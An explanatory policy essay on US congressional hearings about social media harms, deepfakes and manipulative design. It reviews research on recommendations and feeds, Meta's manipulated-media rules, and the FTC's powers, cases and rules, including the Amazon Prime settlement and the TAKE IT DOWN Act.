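Showing that social media caused the increase is much harder. A year before the hearing, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski had reported that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. That was a correlation, but later studies with stronger designs did find harm. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook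 and 0.04 among those who left Instagram, both small effects.

None of these experiments followed girls of 13 to 18 through years of use. They may also miss effects on whole groups, because a teenager who quits while all her friends stay online could escape pressure but also lose company. In internal Facebook slides that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, 32 percent of teenage girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. These were the girls' own judgments, so they cannot establish the cause of a national trend, but members would have learned more from them in 2020 than from a graph of depression rates. Harris was probably right that social media harms some teenagers, but his evidence did not show that it caused most of the rise.

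Harris's claim about YouTube was easier to test. He told Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, to imagine all its videos in a line from calm science to "Crazy Town". Wherever viewers started, he said, the system would always steer them toward the crazy end because that kept them watching. He said that two years earlier YouTube would show anorexia videos to a girl who had watched a dieting video, and that it had recommended flat Earth theories hundreds of millions of times. He did not say how many people watched the recommended videos.

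YouTube had changed its system in January 2019 to recommend fewer such videos, so later audits cannot fully test what Harris described. Marc Faddoul and colleagues (2020) found that recommendations of conspiracy videos had fallen by about 40 percent since the change was announced. But Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, which includes the period Harris discussed, and found little sign that recommendations were driving people to far-right videos. Many viewers followed links from other sites or sought the videos out.

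Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked 1,181 people in 2020 and found that fewer than 1 percent of them accounted for about 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. These viewers mostly subscribed to such channels already and tended to have high levels of racial or gender resentment. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) audited YouTube with 100,000 automated accounts and found that it recommended videos that matched an account's politics. For right-leaning accounts, these videos became somewhat more extreme as the account kept watching. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a video site built to resemble YouTube. Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions, at least in the short term.

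So recommendations can narrow what someone sees, but the evidence is against the idea that they pull everyone toward extremes. Harris's broader claim, that ranking for attention affects politics, has held up better. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Showing people fewer hostile partisan posts made them feel about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing them more had the opposite effect. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election had found no such effect from changing to a chronological feed, so the results depend on the platform,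 the period and which posts the algorithm promotes.

### What the chief executives said

At the joint hearing in March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg blamed the country's divisions mainly on its political and media environment. Jack Dorsey of Twitter said people should have more control over the algorithms that affect them. He also described Birdwatch, an experiment in which users wrote corrections to one another's posts.

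Bickert, Donovan and Harris met again a month later as witnesses at a Senate hearing on algorithms (Hendrix, 2021, *Opening Testimonies*). Facebook maintained that it did not reward its News Feed teams for increasing the time people spent there. Harris replied that the company still measured engagement in other ways, such as the number of sessions and weekly users, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google employee*. Both statements could be true, and senators had no internal data to test them. That autumn, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen disclosed documents that strengthened Harris's case. In them, Facebook's own researchers warned that a 2018 change, which gave more weight to comments and reshares, was rewarding outrage.

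### From removal to labels

Facebook kept the main conditions of its 2020 policy for four years. In May 2023 a user posted real footage of Biden putting an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest, looped so that he seemed to be groping her. Meta left it up because it was not made with AI and did not show him saying words he hadn't said. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, agreed in February 2024 that the video did not break the rules, but called the rules "incoherent". It said Meta should focus on the harm a video might do rather than how it was made, and should cover audio and invented actions as well as invented speech. Schakowsky had raised many of these points with Bickert in 2020.

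The Board also wanted Meta to label manipulated media instead of removing it, unless it broke another rule. That April, Bickert announced that Meta would do so, and in July it stopped removing videos under the old policy. Its first label, "Made with AI", annoyed photographers who had only retouched their pictures, so Meta changed the wording to "AI info". It reserved a more prominent label for altered media that carried a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter, whether or not AI was involved.

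In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's fact-checking program in the United States, and it closed in April. Its replacement, Community Notes, is based on the system that grew out of Dorsey's Birdwatch. Users write notes, and Meta publishes one only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. A note does not reduce a post's distribution, which addresses part of Bucshon's complaint but also removes the penalty Bickert had presented as Facebook's answer to cheapfakes. Meta reported in 2025 that it had published about 6 percent of the first 15,000 notes.

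Under these rules, an American who posted the slowed Pelosi video in 2026 would probably face fewer consequences than in 2020. The video was made without AI, so Meta would not give it an AI label, and no fact-checker would rate it. It would circulate normally unless Meta gave it the high-risk label, and any correction would depend on other users agreeing on a note. Facebook would once have deleted a convincing AI video of Pelosi saying something she never said, but such a video would now normally stay up with a label.

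### Elections and sexual abuse

The day before the 2020 hearing, Newcomb (2020) wrote in *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off ‘Cat and Mouse’ Game* that a deepfake could start a war or sway an election. Clarke was worried about Russia and China. Jeff Westling of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, was calmer. In a letter in the hearing record (*Hearing on “Americans at Risk”*), he argued that society would adapt to deepfakes and that their harms would diminish.

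On elections, the evidence from 2024 mostly favors Westling. The Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI fakes changed the result of the American, British or French elections that year, though some people did try to deceive voters. In January, robocalls imitating Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which cheapfakes were about seven times as common as AI fakes, which supports Donovan. Meta, which closed the American part of its fact-checking program within months, said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

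Campaigns have since begun making deepfakes themselves. In October 2025, ahead of the 2026 midterms, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, saying words he had given to a reporter in an interview. Facebook's 2020 policy would not have covered the video, because Schumer did say the words. A month after the midterms, it is too early to know whether such ads changed many votes.

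Harris had also warned that people would start dismissing real videos as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested this between 2020 and 2022 in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who called a true scandal misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen a video of it. Convincing AI video was not yet widely available, so the result may not last.

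Westling's prediction has held up poorly on sexual abuse. Donovan's written statement cited a 2019 report that 96 percent of deepfakes were pornography, mostly of women. Pallone and Clarke both raised the problem, but members spent far more time on politicians and foreign interference. The analyst Genevieve Oh counted more than 415,000 pornographic deepfake images uploaded to the ten leading sites in 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a House hearing that year. In a survey that the child safety group Thorn published in 2025, one in eight people aged 13 to 20 said they knew someone who had been targeted with a fake nude.

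The tools have also moved onto mainstream platforms. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days. Bickert had told members that Facebook would remove pornographic deepfakes under its ban on nudity. That rule applies to pictures posted on Facebook, so it cannot help a teenager whose classmates make one with an app and share it in private messages.

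## Legal arguments about the FTC, and the laws that followed

Laura Moy told members in 2017 that the FTC was too weak to protect people online, and Gus Hurwitz told them in 2020 that it had barely used the powers it already had. Both were talking mainly about Section 5 of the FTC Act, which is general enough that it could cover almost any trick on a website. They disagreed about how much it covers in practice and what the FTC can do to a company that breaks it.

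### A hidden exit under Section 5

"Unfair" and "deceptive" practices have separate tests. The FTC (1983) set out the deception test in a letter to John Dingell, who then chaired Energy and Commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people, acting reasonably, about something likely to affect their choices. Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute in 1994. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45* (2018), a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

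Suppose a video service charges $15 a month. Its cancellation page has a large blue button marked "Keep my benefits" and, far below it, a pale gray link marked "Continue" that subscribers can use to cancel.

Nothing on the page is false, but the FTC judges the overall impression, and it could argue that the page makes people think they have already canceled or cannot cancel online. The mistake matters to them because of the price. It would be harder to prove what reasonable people believed. A company is not liable for every misunderstanding, such as the FTC's example of the few people who might think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. Hurwitz saw the same difficulty. He thought a false claim that only a few items were left was an easy case, but that obscuring how to close a window might require more evidence.

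An unfairness claim fits the hidden link better. If 100,000 people a month open the page to cancel, and 20,000 give up and pay for another month, those 20,000 lose $300,000. The company would reply that customers could have scrolled down. The FTC could answer with the company's own records of how many people tried and failed to cancel, or with a randomized trial against a plain page, like the one Luguri and Strahilevitz ran. The company might add that some customers welcome a last-minute discount, but the company could offer it next to a visible cancel button.

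In the 1983 letter, the FTC also explained that it hesitates to bring deception cases over cheap, frequently bought products, because their sellers want customers to come back. Hurwitz similarly expected competition to punish bad design. But the fear of losing customers is a weak restraint on how a company designs its cancellation page, since the people looking for that page are already leaving.

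This case is easier to make under a more specific law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. It requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms, get informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC would only have to prove that the company had not provided a simple way to stop the charges, without proving what anyone believed about the gray link.

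### What Moy, Hurwitz and Harris wanted

Moy's main complaint was that the FTC has great difficulty making rules. Most agencies can publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final rule. For most consumer protection rules, the FTC must follow the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, which also requires an earlier round of notice, a finding that the practice is widespread, and hearings where interested parties can cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee record, Moy called this "as a practical matter nearly impossible". She mentioned exceptions for children's privacy and the security of financial data, where Congress had given the FTC separate powers.

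She said that without rules, the FTC could act only after a company had broken the law, and often after people had been hurt. In privacy cases it almost always waited for a company to break a promise in its privacy policy, which gave companies a reason to promise little. She slightly understated the FTC's reach, since earlier that year it had used its authority over unfair practices against Vizio, whose televisions tracked what people watched.

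Moy was right about penalties. Section 5 lets the FTC seek fines from companies that violate its orders or knowingly violate its rules, but generally not for a first offense under Section 5 itself. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because it was already under a 2012 FTC order. Moy wanted ordinary rulemaking, civil penalties and no weakening of stronger state laws. She also worried that a pending Ninth Circuit case would leave internet providers beyond the FTC's reach, but the court ruled for the FTC three months later.

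Hurwitz wanted the FTC to use its existing authority first. He wrote that it had avoided rulemaking largely because of "misunderstandings" of the law dating back to court defeats in the 1980s. At the hearing, he called for more rules and more lawsuits, arguing that nobody would know the limits of the FTC's authority until it tested them. If its powers fell short, he said, it should report that to Congress.

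He also feared that rules against bad design would restrict good design too. Researchers had called it a dark pattern when PlayStation displayed its 12-month subscription in larger text than its one-month option, but Hurwitz thought most customers might prefer the cheaper annual rate. He preferred solutions like the one browser makers found for pop-up windows, which they block by default but let users allow on particular sites. If Congress did act, he thought companies should be able to defend a design with records made at the time showing that they had considered customers' interests. He wanted the usual first remedy to be an order to stop, but Moy argued for fines because a company that can keep the money it made before such an order has little reason to stop sooner.

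Tristan Harris also wanted to extend the authority of existing agencies rather than create a new one. Under the "digital update" he proposed, agencies such as the Departments of Education and of Health and Human Services would also cover their subjects online. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee record for 2020, he suggested that the health department audit Facebook every quarter, asking how many users in each age group were addicted and what the company would do to reduce the number.

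The plan's advantage is that Facebook has data no outside researcher can get. However, checking a phone 100 times a day is not a diagnosis of addiction, and Facebook itself would be counting the people it had harmed. Congress would also have to give the health department new powers. The FTC can already order companies to submit reports, and in December 2020 it ordered nine social media and video companies, including Facebook and YouTube, to report on their data practices, how they measured engagement and how they affected children. The FTC took almost four years to publish its staff's findings, in September 2024, so quarterly audits would need much simpler questions or many more staff.

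### Refunds, fines and Amazon

For decades the FTC got refunds for consumers by going straight to court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows a "permanent injunction". According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, courts agreed until 2019 that such an injunction could include refunds, but that year the Seventh Circuit reversed its own precedent. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion, holding that an injunction stops future conduct and does not return money.

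The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19. If a company has broken no specific rule, however, the agency must first win an administrative case and then go to court. It must also show, as Hurwitz had explained in his testimony, that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". This is hard to prove when the conduct is a design choice such as a gray link.

AMG was the kind of test Hurwitz had asked for, but it weakened his claim that existing law was probably enough. It showed Congress exactly which power the FTC lacked. In July 2021 the House passed a bill to restore that power, sponsored by Tony Cárdenas, the subcommittee's vice chair in 2020, but the Senate never voted on it. PYMNTS reported that FTC commissioner Mark Meador was still asking for the power at a 2026 oversight hearing.

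The FTC has obtained large sums since then. In December 2022 the games company Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds because the button layout in Fortnite led players to buy things by accident. The FTC brought that case under Section 5 alone, which supports Hurwitz, but Epic settled, and a company that fought the case could have made the FTC go through the longer process.

The Amazon case most closely resembled the hidden exit. The FTC sued in June 2023 under Section 5 and ROSCA, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Settles FTC Suit Alleging Prime Membership Trickery for $2.5 Billion* (2025). The agency accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making them cancel through a process the company called "Iliad". According to the complaint, cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that employees had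 described unwanted enrollments as "an unspoken cancer".

Amazon settled on the fourth day of the jury trial in September 2025. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion to customers, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon must now give people a clear button to decline Prime, and let them cancel as easily as they joined and by the same method. An outside monitor checks that Amazon complies. Before the trial, the judge had ruled that Amazon broke ROSCA by taking billing details before disclosing the terms, and had rejected its argument that the law was too vague.

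Hurwitz was right that existing law could cover this kind of design. But the fine depended on ROSCA, because violating it carries the same penalties as violating an FTC rule. Under Section 5 alone, the FTC could not have obtained a penalty for a first offense and, after AMG, would have had no quick way to get refunds. So Congress had already done for subscriptions roughly what Moy wanted it to do for privacy. Even so, this was only the third ROSCA case to produce a civil penalty, according to TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case*.

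### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC also tried rulemaking. In October 2024, after five years, it finished a rule requiring companies to make canceling a subscription at least as easy as signing up. The rule covered sales by phone and in person as well as online, which addressed Hurwitz's objection to singling out websites. It also avoided most of his concern about good design, because it compared a company's cancellation process with its own sign-up process and did not tell designers how either should look.

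On 8 July 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Eighth Circuit struck down the FTC's rule requiring easy cancellation. The FTC had first estimated the rule's yearly effect on the economy at under $100 million, so it skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. An administrative law judge then found that the effect would be larger. The FTC published an analysis with the final rule, but the court held that this was too late for the public to comment on it. The judges did not decide whether the FTC could require easy cancellation.

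That outcome supports Moy's argument, since the mistake concerned a step that ordinary rulemaking would not have required. But "nearly impossible" was too strong, because in 2024 the FTC used the same procedure to ban impersonation of businesses and government agencies, and to ban fake reviews, which Cathy McMorris Rodgers had complained about in 2020. In December 2025 the FTC asked for comments on a petition to restart work on the cancellation rule.

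### The reports of 2022 and the appropriations law

FTC staff published *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* in September 2022, after a 2021 workshop. The report described disguised ads, buried fees, difficult cancellation and tricks that get people to share data. It was close to what Hurwitz had suggested, but it mostly explained how existing law applied and did not list gaps for Congress to fill.

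The other report, *Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, came out in June 2022 because Congress had required it. In 2020 Rodgers and Bobby Rush, an Illinois Democrat, both members of the subcommittee, had introduced the American COMPETE Act, which ordered studies of AI and other new technologies. Congress included it in the appropriations law of December 2020. One provision required the FTC to study how AI could help address online harms, including deepfakes and fake reviews. Rodgers had argued at the January 2020 hearing for using AI to "fight fire with fire", but the act does not mention the hearing, so this does not prove that the hearing led to the law.

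In its answer, the FTC warned Congress against relying on AI to police content, because the tools were often inaccurate, could be biased and might encourage more surveillance. One of the five commissioners dissented. The FTC was assessing the tools of early 2022, before platforms could use chatbot-style models to read a post in context. Its judgment of their accuracy is therefore out of date, but its concern about surveillance does not depend on how well the tools work.

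### The bills

Yvette Clarke introduced the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act in June 2019, before the hearing on manipulation. It would have required people who made deepfakes to add a digital watermark and a visible or spoken notice. Someone who left these out to humiliate a person sexually, commit fraud or interfere in an election could have gone to prison for up to five years, and victims could have sued. Clarke reintroduced the bill in 2021 and 2023, but it never passed the House. People who make fake pornography anonymously are unlikely to label it, and a label does little for the victim, who is humiliated even if every viewer knows the picture is fake.

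The legislative hearings of December 2021 and March 2022 took up ideas that witnesses had raised earlier. None of these bills passed the House.

| Bill | Hearing | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| DETOUR Act | Dec. 2021 | Banned large platforms from using designs that undermine users' choices |
| Social Media DATA Act | Dec. 2021 | Given researchers and the FTC access to libraries of platforms' ads |
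| Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act | Dec. 2021 | Banned discriminatory algorithms and made platforms explain how theirs work |
| KIDS Act | Dec. 2021 | Banned autoplay and similar features for children under 16 |
| FTC Whistleblower Act | Dec. 2021 | Protected and rewarded people who report violations to the FTC |
| TELL Act and Internet Application I.D. Act | Dec. 2021 | Made websites and apps disclose certain links to China |
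| Algorithmic Accountability Act | March 2022 | Made companies assess automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing |
| Banning Surveillance Advertising Act | March 2022 | Banned most ad targeting based on personal data |

Kathy Castor, who sponsored the KIDS Act, had asked Harris about autoplay in 2020. The DETOUR Act was older, and Hurwitz had cited the Senate version in his testimony. That bill covered any interface with the "purpose or substantial effect" of impairing a user's autonomy, which could include PlayStation's larger text if it led enough people to choose the annual plan. Hurwitz's objection is much stronger against this bill than against the click-to-cancel rule.

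The American Data Privacy and Protection Act got furthest. After the hearing in June 2022, the full committee approved it 53 to 2 that July. The bill would have limited the data companies could collect to what they needed for permitted purposes, and invalidated consent obtained through a manipulative interface. It would also have required companies to evaluate certain algorithms before using them, and the largest companies to assess theirs every year and send the results to the FTC. Those annual assessments had to cover harm to children and discrimination in housing, credit and employment, including job advertising, so they could have revealed a skew like the one Catherine Tucker found.

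The bill would also have let the FTC fine companies for first offenses and use ordinary rulemaking on several subjects, as Moy had wanted. But it would have overridden most state privacy laws, which she had warned against. Both votes against it in committee came from California Democrats, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, objected that it would weaken her state's protections. The full House never voted on it.

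### Deepfake pornography and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, after the House approved it by 409 votes to 2. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill in 2024, after a classmate made fake nudes of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager. Her case, rather than the 2020 hearing, is the bill's documented origin.

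Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to provide a way for victims to request removal. Within 48 hours of a valid request, they must take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Congress also let the FTC seek fines for a first violation, which is the kind of power Moy had asked for, though it covers only this one harm. Victims no longer have to rely on a company policy like the nudity ban Monika Bickert described.

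The criminal ban took effect when Trump signed the act, but the platform duties have applied for less than seven months, too short a time to judge how well the FTC enforces them. Someone still has to find and report the image, and many people may have seen it by then. Civil liberties groups also object that the act doesn't penalize false removal requests, so a platform may find it safer to delete a lawful picture than to investigate.

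### Privacy and Section 230 in 2026

In 2024 Rodgers, by then chair of the full committee, tried again with the American Privacy Rights Act, but the committee canceled its vote on the bill. Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law. PYMNTS reported that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson asked for one at the 2026 oversight hearing and said the agency would not become a general AI regulator unless Congress told it to.

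Section 230 also remains in force. In May 2024 Rodgers and Frank Pallone, who had disagreed about regulating platforms four years earlier, jointly proposed ending it after 2025 to force Congress to agree on a replacement. Their bill failed. In December 2025 senators from both parties introduced another bill to repeal Section 230, effective two years after becoming law, but Congress has not passed it.
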